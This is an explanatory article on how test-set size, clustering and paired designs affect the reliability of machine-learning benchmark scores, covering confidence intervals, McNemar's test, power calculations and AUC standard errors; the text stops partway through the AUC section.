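# Test-set size and statistical power in benchmarks: why small test sets give unreliable rankings, and how large they should be

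## Why would the same model score differently on another test set?

A machine learning benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers, such as photographs to label, X-rays to read or exam questions to answer, that researchers use to score and compare models. They train a model on one set of examples and score it on another that was not used in training, called the test set or hold-out set. For a classifier, which assigns each example to a category, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. The error rate is one minus the accuracy. Researchers list these scores in papers and on leaderboards, often to a tenth of a percentage point, and call the top-scoring model "state of the art".

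A test set is a finite sample, and other examples of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. This chance variation is larger on smaller test sets, and on a small enough one it can exceed the gaps between the models being compared. The statistics for handling it are old, but Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that work on language-model evaluation had largely ignored them, and the common practice was to print the highest score in bold.

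### The test set as a sample

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier cares how often it will be right on future patients, and the test images are only a guide to that. Statisticians therefore treat the test examples as a random draw from a much larger population of similar examples, which Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Nobody can observe the model's true accuracy on that population, and the measured accuracy is an estimate of it. Another test set is a new draw, so it can give a different estimate even though the model is the same.

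A random split can give a test set an uneven mix of classes. The Iris dataset contains measurements of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives an example of a random split that puts 100 flowers in the training set and 50 in the test set. One would expect about 17 of each species in the test set, but it gets 12 Setosa, 22 Versicolor and 16 Virginica. A model that often misclassifies Versicolor will score worse on this test set than on most others.

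The size of these swings follows from a short calculation. Score each test example 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let p be the true accuracy. A single score is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average squared distance from p, the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

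SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1)/√n = 0.3/√n, where n is the number of test questions.

| Test examples | Standard error (points) | 95% of measured scores lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 90% ± 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 90% ± 1.9 points |
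| 10,000 | 0.30 | 90% ± 0.6 points |

Two teams could test the same model on separate sets of 100 examples and report 86% and 94% without either having made a mistake.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Reducing it from ±5.9 points to ±2.9 takes 400 examples instead of 100, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000. The margin also depends on the accuracy p, through the product p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, where 100 examples give ±9.8 points, and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

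The formula doesn't include the size of the training set or the share of the data used for testing, so neither affects the precision of the score. Machine-learning courses usually teach the split as a ratio, and Raschka lists two thirds to one third, 70/30, 80/20, and, for larger datasets, 90/10 as common choices. At 90% accuracy, testing on a fifth of 500 cases gives 100 examples and a margin of ±5.9 points, while testing on 1% of a million cases gives 10,000 examples and a margin of ±0.6. The ratio does affect the model, because every example in the test set is one fewer to learn from. With a small dataset, a test set large enough for a precise score can leave too little training data and make the model worse.

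Many language models choose their words partly at random, which adds a further source of chance because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller splits the variance in scores into the part due to which questions the test contains and the part due to randomness in the answers. In his worked example, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the total variance. The formula above already includes both parts as long as the model answers each question once.

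A confidence interval computed from one test set does not account for a change of population. If the test images come from one hospital and the patients from another with different scanners, the model's true accuracy may differ between the two. A larger test set from the original hospital would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Wrong labels also distort the score in a way that adding more examples with the same labeling errors does not correct.

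### Confidence intervals, significance tests and power

In practice the true accuracy is unknown, so we calculate a range of plausible values for it from the measured score. Suppose the classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right. Using 0.9 for p gives a standard error of 3 points and a range from 84.1% to 95.9%. This is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if we repeated the calculation on many test sets, 95% of the ranges would contain the true accuracy.

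Coverage is the share of repeated test sets for which a method's interval contains the true score. A method with a stated coverage of 95% may achieve less, which makes its users overconfident. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that coverage is a property of the method over a series of test sets. The hospital's single interval, 84.1% to 95.9%, either contains the true accuracy or does not. Among methods with correct coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is best because it locates the true score most precisely.

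A significance test uses the same arithmetic to answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the new classifier is better than its present procedure, which is right 80% of the time, and that this figure comes from so many cases that its uncertainty is negligible. A classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would score between about 72% and 88% on 95% of test sets of 100 images. The test therefore counts a score outside that range as a real difference, so 88 or more right answers count as an improvement. If the classifier and the present procedure are equally accurate, the test will still find a difference about one time in twenty.

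Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% gets at least 88 images right on about 80% of test sets, so the test has about 80% power to detect the improvement, which is the usual target. If the true accuracy is 85%, the classifier reaches 88 on only about a quarter of test sets, so the hospital would miss a real gain of five points about three times out of four. A nonsignificant result on 100 images is therefore very weak evidence that two procedures are equally good.

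The minimum detectable effect turns this around: it is the smallest true difference that a given test set can detect with the target power. Against the 80% procedure it is about 10 points with 100 images, 3.5 points with 1,000 and 1.1 points with 10,000. Miller recommends computing it in advance, to decide whether an evaluation is worth running at all. (When the standard of comparison is a second model with a noisy score of its own, the arithmetic changes.)

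### Why the textbook interval fails

The interval from 84.1% to 95.9% is the Wald interval, the one in most introductory textbooks:

measured accuracy ± 1.96 × √( measured accuracy × (1 − measured accuracy) / n )

The normal-approximation (Wald) interval is weak because it estimates the standard error from the same score whose reliability is in doubt. The clearest case is a perfect score. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a measured error rate of zero, so its estimated standard error is also zero and its interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%.

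Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the Wald interval and found that it is erratic even outside these obvious cases. With 100 examples, the nominal 95% interval has 95.2% coverage if the true error rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Adding examples can also reduce coverage. At a true error rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 examples and then drops to 79.2% at 592.

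That drop happens because errors come in whole numbers. With one error in 591 examples, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5%, so the interval contains the true rate, but with one error in 592 the upper end is just below 0.5% and the interval misses. About 15% of such test sets have exactly one error, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points at once. Brown and colleagues also checked the rules that eleven popular textbooks give for when the interval is safe to use, such as requiring at least 5 or 10 expected successes and failures, and found them of little use. With 40 examples and a true rate of 50%, for instance, the expected counts are 20 and 20, yet coverage is only 91.9%.

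The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, repairs the weak step. For each candidate value of the true accuracy p it computes the standard error that this p would produce, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps p if the measured score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The interval is the set of all values that survive. A perfect score no longer yields zero width, because a true accuracy of 90%, say, has a standard error of its own and can easily produce 20 right answers out of 20. Solving the quadratic equation gives, for X right answers out of n and κ = 1.96:

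(X + κ²/2) / (n + κ²) ± κ√n / (n + κ²) × √( p̂(1 − p̂) + κ²/(4n) )

where p̂ = X/n is the measured accuracy. The centre lies a little closer to 50% than the measured score does, and the pull weakens as n grows.

| Right answers | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |

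Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that behaves almost identically, for 40 examples or fewer. For larger test sets they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers to the count and then applies the Wald formula, so that 90 of 100 becomes 92 of 104. The Wilson interval can be unreliable at extreme accuracies. When the error rate is so low that a test set contains only about 0.18 errors on average, the interval's coverage falls to about 84%, because it misses the true accuracy whenever the test set contains any errors.

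Results from real models are consistent with the theory. André and colleagues took the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 medical image classification tasks and fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs. They treated each distribution as the true population, so they knew the true accuracy and could draw thousands of artificial test sets to count how often each interval contained it. At 10 examples, the Wilson interval had a median coverage close to 95%. Two versions of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the test examples at random with replacement and recomputing the score, reached 91% and 88%. The Wald interval did poorly. From about 25 examples on, the Wilson interval's advantage over the bootstrap was too small to matter.

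Even an interval with correct coverage is too wide to be informative when the test set is tiny. At 10 examples, the typical interval in that study was about 50 points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points took about 250 examples, the number the standard-error formula gives for an accuracy near 80%. The choice of interval matters most for small test sets and for models with almost perfect scores. For a model that scores 70% on 5,000 questions, the Wald formula, which Miller uses, is adequate.

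### When examples are not independent

All of this assumes that the test examples are independent, meaning that whether a model gets one right doesn't help predict whether it gets another right. Test sets often break this assumption. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) points out that several images of one patient share anatomy, acquisition geometry and pathology. A classifier that misreads one of these images will probably misread the others. Similarly, a model that misunderstands a text passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Statisticians call such groups of related examples clusters, and a clustered test set provides less information than the same number of independent examples.

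The usual measure of the loss is the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. For clusters of equal size m it is

DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if examples in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always go right or wrong together. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative.

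A test set of 1,000 images, five from each of 200 patients, with a within-patient correlation of ρ = 0.5 has a design effect of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. It gives about as much information as 333 independent images, so the 95% confidence interval at 90% accuracy widens from ±1.9 to ±3.2 points. The equivalent number of independent images would be the full 1,000 at ρ = 0 and 200, the number of patients, at ρ = 1, where each patient's other four images would add no information.

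Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a methods guide for trials that assign whole classes of students to a treatment, puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.20. If a test set has 1,000 two-dimensional slices, 50 from each of 20 patients' scans, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8 and the slices provide about as much information as 93 independent ones.

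Miller measured the effect on three language-model benchmarks, using the answers of Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension with several questions per passage, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. He compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows for clusters. The clustered version takes the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of questions in the same cluster, the product of the two scores' deviations from the average. Pairs that tend to go right or wrong together give positive products, which increase the variance. The design effect is the squared ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one, and the last two columns are calculated from it.

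| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large. The number of clusters alone is a poor guide to this loss, since RACE-H loses little although its questions also come in groups. Estimating the loss requires measuring the correlation within clusters.

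The bootstrap gives the same protection if it redraws whole clusters. Redrawing images one at a time breaks up the clusters and, where the correlation is positive, makes the interval too narrow. The mammography study redrew patients 2,000 times, kept every image of each patient it drew, and took the middle 95% of the resulting scores as its interval. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, redrew single images for its main intervals and whole video sequences as a check, because its 681 colonoscopy test images came from 273 sequences.

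Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. If a language model answers each of 100 questions five times, the benchmark has 100 independent units, not 500. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes clustered standard errors for this reason.

### One trained model, or a way of training models

"How good is this model?" can refer to one finished classifier with fixed parameters, or to the method that produced it: the architecture, the training procedure and the way of choosing settings. Running the same method again with a different random starting point or different training data produces another classifier with its own true accuracy. André and colleagues study only finished models, because those are what reach patients, and treat the variability of methods as a separate problem.

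The standard error, the intervals and the design effect all describe one trained model. Ten thousand test examples can be enough to estimate that model's accuracy to within 0.6 points, but another run of the same training method could still score two points higher or lower. A researcher who claims that a new training method beats an old one therefore needs several runs of each.

Extra training runs cannot replace test examples. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026), a study of models that predict how lesions grow, had a test set of 38 growth histories from 26 patients. It trained its models repeatedly with different random seeds but used the spread only to judge how stable training was, because the repeats did not increase the number of independent test cases. Averaging 100 such runs and dividing the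 spread by the square root of 100 would give a very small standard error, but only for the method's average score on those 26 patients. The uncertainty about its performance on new patients would be as large as before.

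## How many test examples does it take to tell two classifiers apart?

The number of test examples needed to tell two classifiers apart depends on the size of the accuracy gap and on whether both are tested on the same examples. If they are, it also depends on how often their answers differ. A benchmark usually compares two trained models, so both scores contain chance error. When a classifier is compared with a procedure whose accuracy is already known, only the classifier's score does.

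Suppose classifier A has a true accuracy of 90% and classifier B 91%. A researcher wants 80% power to detect the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level (one false alarm in twenty).

The simplest design gives each model its own test set of n examples. The two scores are then independent, so the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances, and the standard error of the gap is √((pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB))/n). A measured gap is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

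n = 7.85 × (pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)) / gap²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. For 90% against 91% this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0819) / 0.01², or about 13,500 examples per model and 27,000 in all.

### The table of paired outcomes

Most benchmarks give every model the same examples, which makes the comparison paired. Each example then has one of four outcomes. Here is a possible result for A and B on 1,000 shared examples:

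| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 855 | 45 |
| **A wrong** | 55 | 45 |

Of 1,000 test examples, A gets 900 right and B gets 910. On 900 of the examples, the models are both right or both wrong, so these don't affect the difference between their scores. The difference of ten comes from the other 100, of which B gets 55 right and A gets 45. The disagreement rate, the share of examples that exactly one of the two models gets right, is 10%.

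McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the disagreements. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin, and the test checks whether the split is too lopsided for a fair coin. If one model wins b disagreements and the other wins c, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

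and the difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Here z is 10/√100 = 1. A fair coin produces a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 about a third of the time, so these 1,000 examples do not show which model is better.

The same two accuracies give stronger evidence of a difference when the models disagree on fewer examples. If they disagreed on only 40, and B was right on 25 and A on 15, the scores would still be 900 and 910, but z would be 1.58. A test for the difference between two independent proportions would give the same result however many examples the models disagreed on, because it uses only the two totals. Raschka reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who studied such tests in 1998, preferred McNemar's test.

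### The sample size for a paired comparison

Score each shared example +1 if only B gets it right, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the measured gap. Let d be the true disagreement rate. The squared score is 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere, so its average is d, and the variance of a single score is d − gap². The standard error of the measured gap is therefore √((d − gap²)/n). For two equally good models it would be √(d/n), which puts the threshold for significance at 1.96√(d/n). The measured gap exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if

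gap = 1.96 √(d/n) + 0.84 √((d − gap²)/n)

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − gap²))² / gap²

R. J. Connor published this formula in 1987, and statistics packages still use it, including Stata in its *power pairedproportions* command. It is an approximation, and the SAS documentation describes it as slightly conservative, meaning that it tends to overestimate the number of examples needed by a few. When the gap is small, gap² is tiny next to d, so n ≈ 7.85 × d / gap² gives almost the same answer.

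For 90% against 91% the results are:

| Design | Disagreement rate | Examples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test sets | – | about 13,500 per model |
| Shared, errors unrelated | 17.2% | about 13,500 |
| Shared | 10% | about 7,850 |
| Shared | 4% | about 3,100 |
| Shared, B fixes some of A's errors and adds none | 1% | about 800 |

If two models have accuracies of 90% and 91% and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 17.2% of examples (0.90 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.91). Testing both on the same examples then requires as many examples per model as using separate test sets, but half as many labelled examples in total. Real models tend to fail on the same hard examples, so they disagree less and fewer test examples are needed.

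Less disagreement makes a fixed one-point gap easier to detect because the disagreements split more lopsidedly. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of examples, B wins 55% of the disagreements, and it takes about 785 disagreements to distinguish that from an even split. If they disagree on 4%, B wins 62.5%, and about 125 are enough.

The gap between the classifiers matters even more than the disagreement rate, because the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. At 10% disagreement, detecting a two-point gap takes about 1,960 shared examples, and detecting a half-point gap takes about 31,400.

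Statisticians often describe the overlap between two models by the correlation ρ between their right and wrong answers. When the models' accuracies are close, a paired test needs 1 − ρ times as many examples as an unpaired one, so a correlation of 0.42 gives the 7,850 in the table and one of 0.77 gives the 3,100. In an example from Stata's manual with 100 pairs and success rates of 53% and 43%, power rises from 35% at a correlation of 0.2 to 87% at 0.8. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open language models with one another on four benchmarks. Across the 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many examples as the paired design. Kotawala also warns against applying the 1 − ρ factor to a sample size calculated from the variance of only one model's score, which gives about half the correct number. For accuracies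 of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 examples instead of 1,028.

These figures assume independent examples. If the examples are clustered, the researcher has to multiply n by the design effect, calculated from the differences between the two models' scores. Two models often succeed and fail on the same clusters, in which case most of the clustering effect cancels out in the differences. In Kotawala's data on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, the median design effect for neighbouring models was only 1.9. However, one pair had a gap of 6.6 points that came mostly from a few subjects, and its design effect of 31.5 raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

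### The smallest gap that can be significant

The z statistic is a large-sample approximation. When the models disagree on only a few examples, a researcher can compute the coin-toss probability exactly. If B wins all m disagreements, the matching probability is that of a fair coin landing the same way m times, 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 6.25% for five tosses and 3.1% for six. Five disagreements therefore cannot reach significance at the 5% level, and six can only if they all favour the same model. If the weaker model wins any, the stronger one needs a lead of more than six.

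The smallest lead that can be significant in the exact test is six examples, which is a gap of 6/n when both classifiers are tested on the same n examples. This minimum gap is 6 percentage points with 100 examples, 0.6 points with 1,000 and 0.06 points with 10,000. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) derive it in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* for benchmarks of AI agents, some of which have only a few dozen tasks.

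The floor is a best case, and the required lead grows with the number of disagreements. The last column of the table gives the share of disagreements the better model has to win in the long run for the exact test to have 80% power. These figures come from *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models.

| Disagreements | Least lopsided significant split | Lead | True split for 80% power |
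|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 | 96:4 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 7 | 91:9 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 8 | 87:13 |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 9 | 84:16 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 | 80:20 |

If two classifiers are tested on the same 100 examples and exactly one of them is right on 20 of those, the measured accuracy gap has to be at least 10 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The true gap has to be about 12 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

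A true gap below the floor can still produce a significant result if luck makes the measured gap larger. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates how often this would happen with 60 tasks, where the floor is 10 points. A method that truly improved 5% of the tasks would reach significance about 7.9% of the time, and 80% power would take 157 tasks. Both figures assume the best case, in which the method never turns a success into a failure.

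The figure of six comes from the exact test, which is stricter than its nominal 5% level. Disagreements come in whole numbers, so the test cannot have a false-alarm rate of precisely 5% and stays below it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0%. The z version averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the models are equally good. The mid-p test, a compromise, subtracts the probability of the observed split from this value. It averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

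The choice of test can change whether a difference counts as significant. In one example from Fagerland and colleagues, a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The p-value was 0.070 with the exact test, 0.039 with mid-p and 0.034 with the z version. They advise against using the exact test at all. The smallest accuracy gap that can be significant drops to 5/n with mid-p and 4/n with the z version, which is still 5 or 4 percentage points on 100 examples.

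### The power of published comparisons

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, used simulation to estimate the power of published comparisons of language-processing models. The researcher assumes a true gap and an agreement rate, draws thousands of artificial test sets on those assumptions, runs the significance test on each, and counts how often it finds the difference in the right direction. In their worked example, the test set has 500 examples, the new model is two points better, and the models agree on 90% of examples, so only the new model is right on 6% of examples and only the old one on 4%. The power is only about 25%. With 2,000 examples it is nearly 80%. Five hundred examples would be enough if the true gap were four points, or if the models agreed on 97.5% of examples.

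Simulation can also estimate power for scores that have no simple power formula, such as BLEU, which rates a machine translation by its overlap with a human one. "With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" (Card et al., 2020) estimates that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

A power analysis comes before the test, when nobody knows how often the models will agree. Card and colleagues suggest measuring agreement on validation data, which developers use while building a model and keep separate from the test set. On the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the gaps and agreement rates of pairs of models on the validation set correlated at 0.99 with those on the test set. To check the method, they compared each submission with the best earlier one. The validation results predicted at least 80% power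 for 19 of 143 submissions, and 14 of those 19 (74%) were significantly better on the test set, about as many as one would expect.

Where the earlier model is not available, they predict agreement from past results. They obtained the answers of ten strong models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and fitted a line to the agreement between every two models:

agreement = 0.414 + 0.582 × (accuracy of the weaker model) − 0.466 × (accuracy gap)

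The fit explained 97% of the variation in agreement. For classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy, it predicts 93.3% agreement, or 6.7% disagreement, and the paired formula gives about 5,200 examples. The line was fitted to the best GLUE models of 2020, and other tasks may need a different one. For a new task without earlier results to fit, "With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" recommends mid-range assumptions from a 1992 paper by Peter Lachenbruch, which gave similar results on GLUE.

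They used the line to estimate the minimum detectable effect for each GLUE task scored by accuracy, with the best model of May 2020 as the baseline. They then compared each estimate with the average gain in papers that had claimed a new record. In WNLI, a model has to decide what a pronoun refers to; in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing; and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

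| Dataset | Test examples | Mean claimed gain (points) | Detectable gap (points) | Claimed gain ÷ detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.72 | 5.26 | 0.33 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 0.39 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 3.89 | 1.23 | 3.2 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| MNLI (mismatched) | 9,847 | 1.29 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
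| QQP | 390,965 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 3.3 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was much smaller than the test set could reliably detect. The best model on WNLI was right 94.5% of the time, so it made about eight mistakes. In the exact test, a successor could be significantly better only if it corrected at least six of those mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected all eight and made one new one. Card and colleagues suggested expanding MRPC and SST-2 or no longer using them to compare models.

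The five larger sets were big enough to detect the average gain, but that average includes the large early advances of models such as BERT. When Card and colleagues predicted the next gain from the accuracy already reached, only QNLI's predicted gain (0.69 points) was larger than the smallest gap its test set could detect. On the matched half of MNLI, the predicted gain was 0.12 points, less than a fifth of the smallest gap its 9,796 examples could detect.

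They also looked back at 57 claims of a new record in 14 papers, most of which had reported no significance test. For each claim, they used the other claims to predict the gain and the agreement between the two classifiers. Only 46% of the comparisons had a predicted power of 80% or more, and about 51% would have been significant. These estimates are rough, since the model for the size of gains explained only 69% of the variation. The true share with adequate power may be lower, because the predictions relied on gains measured on the same small test sets and reported by papers claiming a success.

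### Why significant gaps from small test sets are too large

Low power makes researchers miss real differences and overestimate the ones they find. If B is truly one point better than A and they disagree on 10% of 1,000 shared examples, the standard error of the measured gap is one point, so only a measured gap of about two points or more is significant. Every significant result in B's favour is therefore at least about double its true advantage.

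Gelman and Carlin (2014) define two measures of this distortion in *Beyond Power Calculations*. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Since the true gap between A and B is one point, the average significant gap in points equals the exaggeration ratio. The values below for A and B use a normal approximation.

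| Shared examples | Power | Average significant gap (points) | Significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 7,850 | 80% | 1.1 | practically none |

If a hundred teams each tested A and B on 1,000 fresh examples, about 17 would find a significant difference, and on average they would report a gap of 2.5 points. If only those 17 published, readers would greatly overestimate B's advantage. Significant results often favor the wrong classifier only when power is very low, but they already exaggerate the gap considerably at 50% power. In the 500-example case above, Card and colleagues estimate that the gap is exaggerated by a factor of 1.9, so a true gain of two points would appear as about four.

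A significant result from a large sample can still exaggerate the effect or have the wrong sign if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people, which found that 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Research on human births suggests that any real difference is well below one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

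Such a calculation needs a plausible value for the true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be inflated. For benchmarks, earlier gains on the same task are a natural source, although they are probably inflated too.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the two measures are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the sign error conceptually incoherent and argues that its probability is the same as error rates statisticians already use. To teach people about inflation, he prefers to show them the smallest effect that can reach significance, which for A and B on 1,000 examples is the two-point difference given above. Gelman replied beneath the post that he still recommends the calculations for regular use, and that their main purpose is to explain what happens when people select results by significance. Both accept that the inflation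 occurs but disagree about how best to describe it.

### Unresolved gaps and trivial gaps

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two models are equally good, though it is commonly misread that way. In the table of 1,000 shared examples, B led by one point with a standard error of one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +3 points, so A could be one point better or B could be three points better. Evidence of equality requires the whole interval to lie within a margin too small to matter, which the researcher should fix in advance. Srinivasan and Menzies applied this standard to 34 agent runs on 48 shared software-repair tasks. Their tests could not separate 40% of the pairs of runs, but the 90% interval for the difference lay within ±10 points in only 4.8% of all pairs, so most of the unresolved pairs could differ by more than ten points.

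After a nonsignificant result, computing power from the measured gap adds no evidence that the test set was too small, because power computed this way is only another form of the p-value. Kotawala instead divides the number of examples in the benchmark by the number needed to detect a gap of the measured size with 80% power. He notes that for a single pair of models this ratio also contains the same information as the p-value, and that a ratio below one does not mean the models are equal.

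The ratio does show how fragile a barely significant result is. The language models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B are 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions about how a situation continues. The p-value is 0.049 with the z version of McNemar's test and 0.054 with the exact version, and the ratio is about one half. If the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, it would be significant on only about half of new test sets of the same size, and 80% power would require about twice as many questions.

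With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so significance on a very large test set does not by itself show that the gap matters. A test on QQP's 390,965 examples can detect a gap of 0.11 points, which hardly any user would notice. *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?* (Neumann, Plastino and colleagues, 2020) compared classifiers on 50 datasets and found that relying on the p-value alone can lead to wrong conclusions. It recommends also considering the size of the difference and the power of the test.

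A large test set can make a negligible gap statistically significant, which is a reason to report the gap with its confidence interval rather than a reason to avoid large test sets. If two models disagree on 10% of a million examples and one leads by 0.1 percentage points, the result is highly significant. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16 points, so a reader can see that the lead is real but negligible. With 1,000 examples and the same disagreement rate and gap, the interval would be about four points wide, too wide to tell whether the lead is negligible.

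## Why does AUC need so many examples when one class is rare?

Many classifiers give each case a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. A model that reads X-rays might output a number between 0 and 1 for each image, and the hospital picks a threshold and calls back every patient who scores above it. Accuracy describes only one threshold. It is also a poor guide when one class is rare. If 2% of patients are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate. Researchers in medicine, credit scoring and education therefore often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which covers all thresholds at once.

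Cases in the class of interest, here ill patients, are positives, and all others are negatives. The share of positives in the test set is the prevalence. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of positives that score above each threshold against the share of negatives that do. The area under this curve (AUC) is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if every positive scores above every negative.

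The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. On a test set, it is the average over all pairs of one positive and one negative, where a pair counts 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, calculated it for a radiologic reader who had rated brain scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the patients, 51 were ill and 58 were not, which makes 2,958 pairs. The counts added up to 2,642, so the AUC was 0.893.

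### The standard error of an AUC

Those 2,958 pairs contain far less information than 2,958 independent observations, because every patient appears in many of them. An ill patient whose scan looks normal loses most of 58 comparisons at once. The standard error that Hanley and McNeil give allows for this:

SE = √( [ A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₊ n₋) )

Here A is the true AUC, n₊ the number of positives and n₋ the number of negatives. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. If all positive-negative pairs were independent, only the first term would remain, and the formula would be the one for accuracy with n₊ × n₋ examples. The other two terms account for pairs that share an example. Two pairs with no example in common are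 both ranked correctly with probability A², so Q₂ − A² is the increase in that probability when the pairs share a positive, and Q₁ − A² is the increase when they share a negative.

Q₁ and Q₂ can come from the test data, by counting. Before any data exist, a common shortcut estimates them from the AUC alone:

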